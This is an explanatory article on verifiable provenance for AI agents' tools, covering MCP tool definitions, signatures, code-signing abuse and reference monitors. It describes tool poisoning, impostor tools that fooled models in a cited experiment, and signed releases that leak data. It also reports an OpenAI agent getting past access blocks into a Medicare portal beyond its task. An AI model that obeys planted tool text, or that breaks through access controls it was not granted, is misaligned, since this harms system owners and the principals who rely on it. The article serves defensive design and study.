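# Verifiable Provenance for the Actions Open to an AI Agent

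## AI agents, their tools, and the proposal to record where each action came from

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by acting repeatedly. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. An agent can act only through what others make available to it, such as a payment service, a password for a database, or another agent that accepts requests. Verifiable provenance is the proposal that each possible action should carry a record of its origin, which a machine can check before the action goes ahead. These records are meant to help people oversee agents that act too fast for anyone to watch.

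A language model by itself only produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the model lists the steps, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. Tools let an agent carry out these steps without the user. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, and a tool call is a request to run it with particular inputs.

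### How a tool reaches an agent

Suppose the finance manager of a medium-sized company has told an accounts agent to pay suppliers' invoices of up to 1,000 euros each. The manager is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts and whose authority it uses. To pay an invoice, the agent calls `send_payment`, a tool that an outside firm, the provider, publishes and runs.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The protocol connects a server, which offers tools, to a client inside the manager's application.

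The part of the specification that covers tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lays out the exchange between them. The client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with tool definitions, each of which has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that sets the format of the inputs. The application places these definitions in the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next words, together with the manager's instructions. If the model settles on a payment, it produces something like this:

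`{"name": "send_payment", "arguments": {"payee": "Harlan Paper", "amount_eur": 480}}`

The client passes this to the server as a `tools/call` request, the provider's software moves the money, and the result goes back into the context.

So the model never contacts the bank directly. Ordinary software sits between the model's output and the provider's server, and it can refuse to pass on a call. The component that does this is called the enforcement point, and the proposal cannot work without one.

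### Why the text does not identify its author

The provider writes the description and can put anything in it. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the field is free text with no length limit, and that agent frameworks (the libraries developers use to build agents) copy it word for word into the model's context. They audited the code of twelve frameworks and found no intentional defence against planted instructions in any of them. Nearly all the resistance they measured came from the models, and some models were far easier to mislead than others.

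The rest of the definition helps little, because the specification lists no field for a signature or a verified publisher. It recommends unique names only within one server, so two servers can both offer `send_payment`, and it advises clients not to rely on a server's own name to tell the two apart. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal to add signatures to MCP, describes an attacker who copies a document scanner's name, description, input format and claimed maker. The user's application then shows two identical entries, or merges them and may keep the attacker's because it found that one first. The specification recommends that a person be able to deny any tool call, but that person judges the call by the same unverified description.

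Tool definitions can also carry annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the client already knows whose server it is dealing with.

Even a capable model cannot reliably work out for itself who wrote the text it is given. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes tool definitions and the user's own words as indistinguishable inside the model, where both are sequences of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Applications add labels to mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models follow those labels. They wrapped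 identical web text in different labels and trained a classifier to identify the label from the model's internal state. When they then gave the model text written in a user's style but labelled as tool output, the classifier mostly identified it as the user's. The experiments covered messages and tool results, not tool definitions, but definitions also reach the model as text, and there is no obvious reason why labels should work better for them.

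Newer models resist planted instructions more often. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat and 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes. These are failure rates under deliberate attack, not in everyday use, but an attacker can usually try more than once. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that developers may never fully cure the weakness inside the model. He advises putting more effort into deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do whatever the model outputs. A provenance check at the enforcement point would be such a safeguard.

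### What "affordance" means

"Affordance", a term from psychology, is a useful word for a possible action. Gibson used it in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, for what surroundings offer an animal, such as shelter, water or fire. The designer Don Norman later brought the term into design. In *Affordances and Design*, Norman stresses that for Gibson an affordance was a relationship between the world and an actor, and that it need not be visible, known or desirable.

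In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) extended the term "affordances" to AI. They define a system's available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has. A system that has learned to browse the web cannot do so without an internet connection. With a connection, it can also reach things that nobody gave it directly. For example, a model that is bad at adding six-digit numbers can find a calculator online. They conclude that the potential for harm grows with a system's affordances, even if the model stays the same, and recommend auditing any decision to expand them.

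For provenance, "affordance" needs a slightly narrower sense, meaning one action that an agent's surroundings make possible, whether or not the agent takes it. The accounts agent gains an affordance when the company connects it to `send_payment`, even if it never pays anybody. The kind of audit that Sharkey and colleagues recommend would look at the decision to connect the tool, while a provenance requirement would apply again each time the agent tries to use it.

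### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

The record is useful only if others can detect a forgery, so the proposal relies on standard cryptography. A hash function turns any file or message into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash. A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. The owner combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message.

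A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the steps. Suppose the finance manager wants to sign "pay 480 euros". Let the hash be the remainder when the amount is divided by 7, which is 4. The manager's private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the manager raises the hash to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and takes the remainder on division by 33. This remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the bank raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and again takes the remainder on division by 33. The result is 4, which matches the hash of the message, so the check passes. If somebody changes the amount to 4,800 euros, the hash becomes 5 but the old signature still gives 4, so the bank rejects the message.

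Real systems use enormous numbers, because anyone can work out the private key when the public one is as small as 33. They also need a proper hash function, because the toy one gives 487 euros the same hash as 480, so a signature on one would also pass for the other.

A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not who the holder is or whether the message is new. A dishonest recipient could present the same signed order again next week. To establish identity, the bank can use a certificate, which is a signed statement by a third party, called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a named person or organisation. The bank then needs a reason to trust the certificate authority. At some point it has to accept a key or an organisation without further proof, and that key or organisation is called its trust root.

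### The proposal, and what it could do for oversight

The proposal would allow an agent to carry out an action only if there is a machine-checkable record of who offered the action, when, and under what authority.

"Who" means the actual provider and not the name in a tool's description. "When" matters because a provider can change a tool after a customer has approved it, so the record has to tie the offer to a time and a version. "Authority" means the permission on which the action rests, traced back to the principal. A provider may have every right to publish `send_payment` while a given agent has no permission to pay anyone with it. The enforcement point checks all this and blocks the call if the record is missing or does not hold up. (The wording assumes that somebody did offer the action, which is less clear when an agent writes its own code or clicks through a website.)

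Published designs include parts of this proposal. In Bhatt and colleagues' scheme, the provider signs the whole tool definition, including its version and required permissions. The client checks the signature before the tool reaches the user or the model, and can hide, flag or block a tool that fails the check. Zhou puts a hash of the agent's complete set of tools into its certificate. The agent gets access only while the hash of its current tools matches the one in the certificate, and a person or organisation must authorise the agent again after any change.

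Oversight includes preventing harmful actions, stopping an agent that has started to go wrong, explaining afterwards what happened, and deciding who is responsible. How much such a record would help depends on the task.

Checking records can prevent an action only if its record is missing or false. If a fraudster sends the company a fake invoice for 480 euros and the accounts agent pays it through the genuine tool and within the manager's limit, every record will be in order and the company will still lose the money. Stopping an agent requires a way to interrupt it or withdraw its permissions. A record can only help people find the right permission to withdraw.

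To explain the payment, investigators can use the record to establish whose tool moved the money and who permitted it. To find out why the model chose to pay, they also need a log of its inputs and outputs. David C suggests that developers may need to keep full logs of these and of tool use. Provenance probably helps most with assigning responsibility. If nobody can alter the records unnoticed, the manager, the provider and the agent's developer can argue from the same evidence. Zhou requires tamper-evident records partly so that people can attribute responsibility. Even with such records, a signature identifies only the key used to sign, and that key may have been stolen.

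### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a coding agent, warns that "is this server safe to connect" combines five separate questions, and that people routinely mistake a yes to one for a yes to all. Discussions of provenance have a similar problem, because someone who says that a tool "checks out" could mean any of four things.

They could mean that it is unaltered, which is a matter of integrity. If the definition of `send_payment` has the same hash as the one the company approved, the definition hasn't changed since then. This check is useful, but it only compares the definition with an earlier copy. If the company approved an impostor's tool, the hash will still match. The hash also doesn't cover the software on the provider's machines, which can change while the definition stays the same.

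Authenticity concerns who made the tool. A signature with a certificate can establish this, provided the certificate authority verified the maker's identity correctly and nobody else has obtained the signing key. The signature does not show that the maker is honest. A fraudulent firm can obtain a certificate in its own name and sign a harmful tool, and the check will correctly pass because the firm did make the tool.

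Another question is how the tool was built, including from which source code, on which build system and at whose request. Software security engineers usually mean this by "provenance", whereas the proposal uses the word for the whole record of who, when and under what authority. If an intruder gets into the provider's build system and adds code that copies out customers' bank details, the provider may unknowingly sign the finished software with its real key. The software would still come from the provider and be unaltered since signing, so only evidence about how it was built could reveal the intrusion.

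Finally, authorisation determines whether this agent may take this action now. If the accounts agent tries to pay an invoice for 4,800 euros, the enforcement point should refuse, even if the tool's origins are good, because the manager set a limit of 1,000. But even with permission to pay Harlan Paper 480 euros, the agent may still send the call to somebody else's `send_payment`.

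## Which actions can be said to have been offered

A rule that every action must carry a record of who offered it makes sense only for actions that somebody offered. The company connected the accounts agent to `send_payment` on a particular day, and an outside firm published the tool, so a record can describe both events. But an agent can also do things that nobody planned for, and these are affordances too, just as an unlocked door is one even if it was left unlocked by accident.

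An agent's offered actions are those that an identifiable person or organisation has deliberately made available to it, such as a tool in its list or a service that another firm invites it to use. Its reachable effects are everything it could bring about by taking those actions in any order and with any inputs, given the actual state of the world. The company can write down the offered actions but not the reachable effects, because those depend partly on how other people's systems respond.

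Only offered actions have provenance of their own. An effect that nobody intended has no provider, date of offer or authority that a record could list. At best, investigators can trace it to the offered actions that led to it.

This gap is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file. Checking whether O'Hara has permission to open it is not enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the file's permissions, or the rule about who may change them, and so on. The file's owner cares about every route to the file, but the list of permissions covers only the direct one.

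### What is possible and what is chosen

Zhou proposes a capability-context separation. The capability side consists of the model, its tool definitions and its permissions, which together determine what the agent can do. The context side consists of the conversation and the user's instructions, which determine which of those actions it takes. Both reach the model as the same kind of text, but the software around it handles them separately and can apply different rules to each. Under Zhou's rules, a new tool needs fresh approval, while a new message needs only an entry in a tamper-evident log.

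Suppose a company has approved an agent that can generate code and run tests, and the agent then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. If the software handles a new tool the same way as a new message, nobody gets a warning and the agent's old credentials still work. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation and ties certificates to the agent's set of tools to prevent it.

The division fits the accounts agent well. Connecting `send_payment` expanded what the agent could do, and "pay Harlan Paper's invoice" only selected one of those possible actions. The division also suggests recording provenance for capabilities, since people approve them one by one and could attach a record each time.

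Still, an attacker can plant instructions in a tool's description, which is supposed to fix only what is possible, and so change what the model chooses. Context can also widen what is possible. If an agent with a general web request tool reads an email that contains the password to a supplier's database, it can do something it could not do before, although its list of tools is the same. How well the division holds depends largely on how narrow the tools are.

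### A shell, and code the agent writes

A command shell runs whatever commands it receives. The company that installed it offered the agent one tool, and that tool can have a good provenance record. The agent can then use it to list a folder, install software or delete a database. In a sense the company offered the deletion too, much as lending someone a master key offers them every room. But the record is the same for the deletion as for the folder listing, so the enforcement point can't use it to tell them apart.

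Zhou describes such tools as "formally declared yet semantically unbounded", and sees two ways to govern them. The company can run the shell in a sandbox, a closed environment where commands can reach very little, or let it run freely and monitor it. A sandbox limits the shell's possible effects to something closer to what the company meant to offer. Monitoring doesn't limit them, so it relies on somebody noticing unintended effects in time.

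*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, draws a similar contrast. Anderson judged that a system could be made secure on the machines of the day if users could only send queries to a database, provided that the system checked every reference to the data and nobody had planted a hidden way in. If users could write their own programs, no such assurance was possible. For the same reason, it is safer to give an accounts agent `send_payment` than a shell from which it can run the bank's software.

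Code that the agent writes and runs is harder still, because nobody offered the program, which did not exist until the agent wrote it. Provenance can cover the interpreter, which the company offered, and the libraries the program uses, which outside developers offered. The agent could sign the program, but the signature would show only that the agent wrote it.

Inspecting the code before it runs helps, but has limits. Zhou invokes Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its output is safe. A checker can still refuse every program it cannot show to be safe, but it will then refuse some harmless ones too. The company can also place the enforcement point between the running program and the outside world. A payment requested by the code would then need the same record as one the model requests directly.

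### Web pages, buttons and other agents

With a general web request tool, an agent can fetch any address or send data to it. The tool's provider offered the means, but each website's operator decides what to offer there. An organisation that publishes statistics on an open page has offered them to more or less anyone. The website's certificate identifies the domain, so a machine can already check part of who made the offer. If the agent has guessed an address, it is less clear that anything was offered there. The server may well respond, but a response is poor evidence that anyone meant to invite the request.

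A button on a web page is usually an offer from the site's operator, but a button labelled "download invoice" may come from an advertiser. If the agent's tool only clicks at a point on the screen, the enforcement point receives a pair of coordinates and no sign of the purchase that the click will trigger. The site's operator could solve the problem by publishing a signed description of what the button does and which inputs it takes, which would turn the button into a tool.

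Suppose the accounts agent asks a tax adviser's agent to check an invoice. The adviser's firm offered that service, so the request can have a record. To do the work, the second agent may search a company register or ask a third agent for help, using tools that others offered to it but not to the accounts agent. The record of the first request does not cover these further actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that existing authorisation software usually reduces such a chain to one member, typically the most recent caller. That discards the information needed to judge whether the chain as a whole had the authority to act.

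One unverifiable step can also undermine the rest of a chain. Zhou considers a chain in which nobody can verify that an agent in the middle ran the model it was supposed to run. Every later agent may pass its own checks, but those checks show only that it processed its input faithfully, and the input itself remains unverified. Zhou's theorem is about computation, not offers, but a gap in a chain of provenance records would similarly undermine the records that follow it.

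### Two permitted actions that nobody approved together

The company might give the accounts agent `read_file` and `send_email`, each with a valid record and within its permissions. The agent could then read the payroll file and email its contents to a stranger. Someone offered each of these actions, but nobody offered the combination that leaked the file.

A checker that evaluates each request separately will let an agent read confidential material and then send it outside the company. Tallam proposes that the checker record the session's history and block the agent from sending anything outside once it has read confidential material. This would stop the leak, but a rule without exceptions would also stop an agent whose job is to email payslips.

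Saltzer and Schroeder called controls of this kind "putting strings on information". One of their examples, a system named ADEPT, tracked the secrecy level of everything that went into a new file and gave the file the highest of those levels. They described such mechanisms as rare and incomplete. These mechanisms track the origin of the information, whereas the proposal tracks the origin of the action. What matters here is what the agent had read just before using `send_email`, and a record made when the company offered that action could not contain this. Zhou likewise leaves the content of data flows to other methods.

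### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the agent was researching public spending on medicines and reportedly got past repeated access blocks into areas closed to the public. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

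The government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That report dates the breach to 18 July, but the other accounts put it in June. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and explained that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. It named four agencies, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

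The Australian government had offered the portal's public pages to researchers and anyone else interested. It had not offered the systems behind them, as the access blocks made clear. ABC News reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the agent to somebody scaling a fence and stressed, "It wasn't asked to." So neither the system's owner nor, by his account, the people who set the task had offered the action.

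The action was possible because of a flaw, which no one provided. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that mistakes in design and implementation open paths around the intended limits, and that people don't notice these paths in normal use because normal users don't try improper routes. A system's owner can hardly publish a record for a path they don't know about.

If the agent worked through a general web request tool, a provenance check on that tool alone would not have stopped it, since the tool could have had a flawless record. A stricter rule would allow requests only to addresses that a site's operator had offered. Given the task, the portal would probably have been on that list. The rule would then have helped only if the list separated the public pages from everything behind them, and if the enforcement point could determine from a request which of the two it would reach. The second condition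 may be hard to meet because requests that exploit a flaw can look much like permitted ones.

One advantage of the stricter rule is that it rejects anything without a record. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, partly because people soon notice a mistake in a list of permissions, which tends to block something legitimate. A mistake in a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed because it tends to let something through.

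### Why every route has to pass a check

Refusing by default works only if the agent cannot bypass the refusal. Anderson wrote for an air force that wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume some of them were malicious. The study's central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

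Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.

Anderson's study applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read from or write to a device, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the computer did not always invoke the mechanism. The operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, so treating the operating system itself as the mechanism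 would not have met the requirements either. Teams that tried to break in had succeeded several times.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The proposal also requires identifying the source of the offer. Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that their principles serve best as warnings and are not absolute rules.

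An agent can get round a provenance check if it has another way to perform the same action. Suppose the enforcement point in front of `send_payment` correctly refuses a payment of 4,800 euros. If the agent also has a shell on a computer where somebody has saved the password to the company's bank account, it can log in to the bank's website and make the payment there, even though the check worked as designed. To prevent this, the company could take away the shell, force all the computer's network traffic through the enforcement point, or keep the password where only the enforcement point can use it. Without at least one of these measures, none of which involves a signature, the signatures on `send_payment` don't prevent the payment.

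Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely also applies here. A short program that compares each call with a list of permissions can meet it, but a second language model that judges whether each call seems reasonable cannot, because nobody knows how to test such a model completely. The model might be useful as an extra safeguard, but it shouldn't be the reference monitor.

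Tallam extends mediation to seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. In principle, this would catch a plan to read the payroll file and email it out before the agent took either step. But a plan is only text the model has produced, and the agent may depart from it, so checking each actual call remains essential. Tallam has tested the core of the design for internal correctness, but not yet against a benchmark with live agents.

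Even complete mediation inside a company covers only that company's systems. OpenAI could control which requests left its systems, but only the operators of the Medicare portal could check what those requests did after they arrived.

### How large a unit should one record cover?

A provenance record for a whole tool applies equally to every action the tool can perform, just as a vault gives everything inside it the same protection. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, anyone with the combination can take any of the diamonds. A valid record for `send_payment` lets the enforcement point tell the genuine tool from an impostor, but it does not distinguish a payment to a regular supplier from a payment to a stranger.

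Smaller units allow finer distinctions, but the number of records grows quickly. Suppose the accounts agent can use `read_file` on 40 folders, `send_email` with 25 addresses and `send_payment` with 200 suppliers. It makes 200 calls a day, 250 days a year.

| What one record covers | Number of records | What a check could then distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 3 | The genuine `send_payment` from a copy |
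| A tool used on one target | 265 | An approved supplier from a stranger |
| A single call | 50,000 a year | Today's payment from a repeat of last week's |
| Two targeted actions in a given order | 70,225 | Reading payroll and then emailing a stranger, from either action alone |

The second figure is 265 (40 + 25 + 200), and the last is 265 squared. Sequences of three actions would need more than 18 million records.

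Tool updates multiply the totals again. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. If the accounts agent's three tools changed every week and each of the 265 records included a tool version, the company would have to issue 13,780 records a year.

Computers can handle such numbers, but a manager is supposed to authorise the actions. A careful person might review 265 combinations of tool and target once, but nobody will review 70,225 pairs. If the manager approves them all with one click, the result is the same as using the single vault.

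The company can avoid much of this by putting a condition in the record. For example, one record could permit payments of up to 1,000 euros each to any supplier on the approved list. The manager would approve this rule once, and the enforcement point would check each payment against it. This works because the call includes the payee and the amount. A shell call, however, contains only a command, and the enforcement point often cannot work out what the command will do.

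## Who offered the action: code signing and the identity of the provider

A provenance record has to identify the provider by something an impostor cannot copy, which rules out the tool's name and description. Software companies solve the same problem for the programs they distribute with code signing, which attaches a digital signature to each release. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) write that firmware, operating systems and mobile apps all need this protection against forgery.

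### Signing a release and checking it

Suppose the provider of `send_payment` distributes it as a program that customers run on their own machines. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) describes how code signing works on Windows, and many other platforms work similarly.

The provider first obtains a certificate for its public key from a certificate authority. When a new version is ready, the provider hashes the program and signs the hash. It can also send the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The customer receives the program, signature, certificate and timestamp together.

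The customer's computer then runs four checks:

1. It hashes the program and checks that the signature matches.
2. It looks at who signed the certificate. That authority may hold a certificate from another authority, so the computer follows the chain until it reaches a root certificate on its own list of trust roots. If the chain ends anywhere else, the check fails.
3. It compares the timestamp with the certificate's dates, because the provider must have signed before the certificate expired.
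4. It finds out whether the authority has revoked the certificate, either from a published list or by querying the authority's server.

Timestamps let a program's signature remain valid after its certificate expires, but they make revocation harder. Suppose a certificate runs from March 2026 to March 2027. A thief copies the private key on 1 June and signs malware the same day, and the provider notices on 1 August. If the authority revokes the certificate as of 1 August, the malware's signature still passes verification because its timestamp is earlier. If the authority backdates the revocation to March, the malware fails verification, but so does every genuine release signed with that certificate. The correct revocation date is 1 June, which the authority may not know.

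NIST (2018), the US standards agency, describes a valid signature as proof that nobody has modified the code and of "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed". More precisely, it shows that someone who held the private key signed these exact bytes. It also shows that a certificate authority the customer trusts had linked the key to a name, and had not revoked that link when the customer last checked. The signature does not show that the code is harmless or how the publisher built it.

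### Publisher, operator and registry

Three separate organisations may be behind `send_payment`: a payment firm that publishes the software, a hosting company that operates the server running it, and a registry that lists it for customers.

The publisher's signature covers the software, but it doesn't show that the hosting company runs the signed version or keeps the payment details private. A web certificate can identify the operator's domain, but not the software's author. A registry listing shows at most that the tool met the registry's own rules, which may require little. The official MCP Registry collects information about public servers and leaves further security checks to services that build on it, as Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues (2026) note in *Cartograph*.

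A record of who offered an action should therefore name the publisher and the operator separately. For a payment, the operator probably matters more, since it receives the agent's instructions and moves the money.

### An experiment with impostor tools

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) examine how much it matters if the record is missing and the model has to choose a tool by name and description. They set up two MCP servers, one genuine and one run by an attacker. The genuine server offered one tool, `data_fetch_and_store`, which fetches a dataset and saves it. The attacker's server also offered one tool, and the attacker could choose only how to present it.

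They varied three features of the impostor:

- Its name was either identical to the genuine one or unrelated.
- Its description was unrelated, an exact copy, or a version of the original with added claims such as "enterprise-approved".
- Its input format either accepted the same inputs as the genuine tool or did not.

This gives twelve combinations. For each one, five models received ten wordings of the same request five times each, for 50 trials per model. The table shows seven of the combinations. Each figure is the percentage of trials in which the model chose the impostor, followed in brackets by the percentage in which it asked the user for clarification.

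| What the impostor matched | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (20) | 2 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Name and description | 0 (22) | 0 (0) | 0 (46) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Name and input format | 0 (22) | 28 (0) | 60 (22) | 12 (0) | 40 (0) |
| Description and input format | 0 (0) | 22 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Name, description and input format | 6 (94) | 100 (0) | 84 (16) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
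| Name and input format, with added claims in the description | 26 (74) | 100 (0) | 70 (30) | 96 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Input format only, with added claims in the description | 0 (22) | 50 (0) | 42 (56) | 4 (0) | 20 (0) |

A copied name alone had almost no effect, while the input format made the largest difference. When the impostor had the right name and description but could not accept a dataset's identifier, no model ever chose it. When it could accept the identifier, the models chose it 78% of the time on average. The models seem to have chosen tools by whether they could do the job. That is a reasonable way to choose between genuine tools, but it does not protect against a good imitation.

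Models that can't tell two tools apart should choose each about half the time, yet three models chose the impostor every time. Something incidental, such as the order of the tools in the list or a small difference in format, may have determined the choice. If so, the rate could be well below 100% in another set-up, but the models would still be unable to tell the tools apart.

Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. This did not help the three models that chose the impostor in all 50 trials, probably because the definitions did not show which tool came from that provider.

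Claude Sonnet 5 mostly asked the user, which is much better than silently choosing the impostor. But the user may see two entries with the same name and description, and have no better basis for choosing than the agent does. If the agent is paying invoices overnight, there may be nobody to ask. Claude also chose the impostor in 26% of trials when the description contained claims of approval, compared with 6% when it didn't.

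Models usually chose an impostor more often when there were more of them. In a separate run, GPT-5.4 chose an impostor that matched only the name in 4% of trials with one impostor and 28% with ten. However, DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 28% to zero as the number of impostors matching both the name and format increased.

These results come from one harmless task, and Anbiaee and colleagues warn that rates may differ for other kinds of tool. A model might be more careful with a payment, and newer models may ask more often. But no model, however careful, can identify the provider from two definitions that don't include that information.

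### A verified stranger is still a stranger

Anbiaee and colleagues recommend tying each tool to a verified provider, for example with a signed definition that the client checks. None of their twelve conditions includes such a check, so the case for it rests on reasoning. When the company approves `send_payment`, its client stores, or "pins", the provider's public key and from then on treats the name and key together as the tool's identity. If the model picks a second `send_payment` with a different key, the enforcement point refuses the call, however convincing the tool's description is.

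This works because the company has already decided whose tool it wants. A client that accepts any valid signature gains much less. In the last row of the table, the impostor used its own name and described itself as approved. If a fraudulent firm signed such a tool in its own name, the company would know which firm had signed it but would have no reason to trust that firm.

QuartzLine is a Windows program that displays PDF files and secretly accepts commands from an attacker's server. According to Rogue Authority's *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026), an analysis written by an AI model, it had a valid signature from a telecoms company in Guangzhou. The signer held a premium certificate, for which the certificate authority investigates applicants more thoroughly. But the program gave three different names for itself and its maker, and none matched the signer. A computer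 that required only a valid signature would have accepted the program until the authority revoked the certificate, while one that required a particular publisher's signature would have refused it from the start.

People who approve a signer by name can also misread it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, give the example of "AppIe", with a capital "i" in place of the "l". Comparing keys avoids this only if the company got the right key, perhaps from its contract with the provider.

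### Stolen keys and fraudulent certificates

Criminals have exploited code signing since it came into wide use. In 2001 the certificate authority VeriSign issued two certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to be a Microsoft employee.

Kim and colleagues searched antivirus records for malware with correct signatures. They counted a file only if at least 20 antivirus products had flagged it, and still found 189 samples, signed with 111 certificates. They concluded that the private keys of 72 certificates had probably been compromised, and that certificate authorities had issued another 27 to people impersonating real companies. Eight publishers confirmed that criminals had misused their certificates, and five of them had not known. Authorities had revoked only 24% of the 111.

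The newer study by Zhao and colleagues covers 3.2 million signed malicious files. Most of the files had signatures that Windows would reject, but 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities had also been used to sign malware. Authorities had revoked 17.56% of these certificates, a lower share than in 2017, though the two samples differ so much in size and selection that revocation may not have got worse. At the time of the study, 91,346 malware samples still passed Microsoft's verification tool.

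Both studies show that a determined criminal can get a valid signature. They began with malicious files, so they don't measure how likely a signed program is to be malicious, and the proportion may well be tiny. Certificates are also sold on an underground market, and *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading vendors there.

More recently, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold signing as a service to other criminals. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how the group abused the company's own signing service to create over a thousand short-lived certificates, which Microsoft has revoked. The group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to get its credentials, and charged between $5,000 and $9,000, according to The Hacker News (2026). The signatures made malware more likely to pass security checks, according to Microsoft's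 *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). Zhao and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, had found so little abuse of Microsoft's certificates that they thought its controls might be highly effective.

Attackers also target certificate authorities. They got into a system at DigiCert, one of the largest, through a screenshot in a support request, according to Antipov (2026) in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* ("75 Stolen DigiCert Signatures and a 2008 Trojan").

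If an agent's client pins a tool provider's key, it will refuse tools signed by a fraudster who obtained a certificate in the provider's name, because the fraudster's key is different. It will still accept tools signed with a key stolen from the provider. In the 2017 data, likely theft was well over twice as common as impersonation, so pinning would have left the larger problem unsolved. Better key protection would help prevent theft, though it has drawbacks.

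A signature is also useless if software doesn't check it properly. Kim and colleagues copied old signatures from other programs onto five pieces of ransomware. The signatures could not match their new files, yet 34 antivirus products that detected the original ransomware missed at least one of the altered copies. An enforcement point that looks for a signature without verifying it would fail in the same way.

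### A genuine publisher can ship harmful code

The provider, or a single dishonest programmer there, can hide harmful code in a release and sign it, even if nobody has stolen the key and the company chose its provider carefully. This is the main objection to relying on signatures. For example, the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression library, reached users in releases that a maintainer had signed.

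Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on MCP tools in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. They wrote 52 releases with hidden code for five servers. Each release had a valid signature from the expected publisher and did its advertised job. The hidden code tried to leak confidential data, often by adding it to a request the tool was allowed to send. For example, a tool that reads scanned documents may send an invoice to an outside text-recognition service. If the tool secretly adds a salary sheet from an earlier task, the signature is valid and the destination is approved, but the service receives data it should never see.

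They ran 51 attacks three times each, 153 runs in all, under a series of defences.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Valid signature and pinned key | 74.5% |
| The same, with secrecy labels on what the tool returns | 70.6% |
| Labels, and limits on the files and destinations the tool can reach | 33.3% |
| Labels, and a restart of the tool for every call | 9.8% |
| A clean copy of the tool for every call, holding all the call's data | 5.9% |
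| Separate clean copies, each holding only what its destination may see | 0% |

The signature check stopped none of these attacks because every release was correctly signed. Some runs under the first defence had no leak, but only because the hidden code failed to send anything out.

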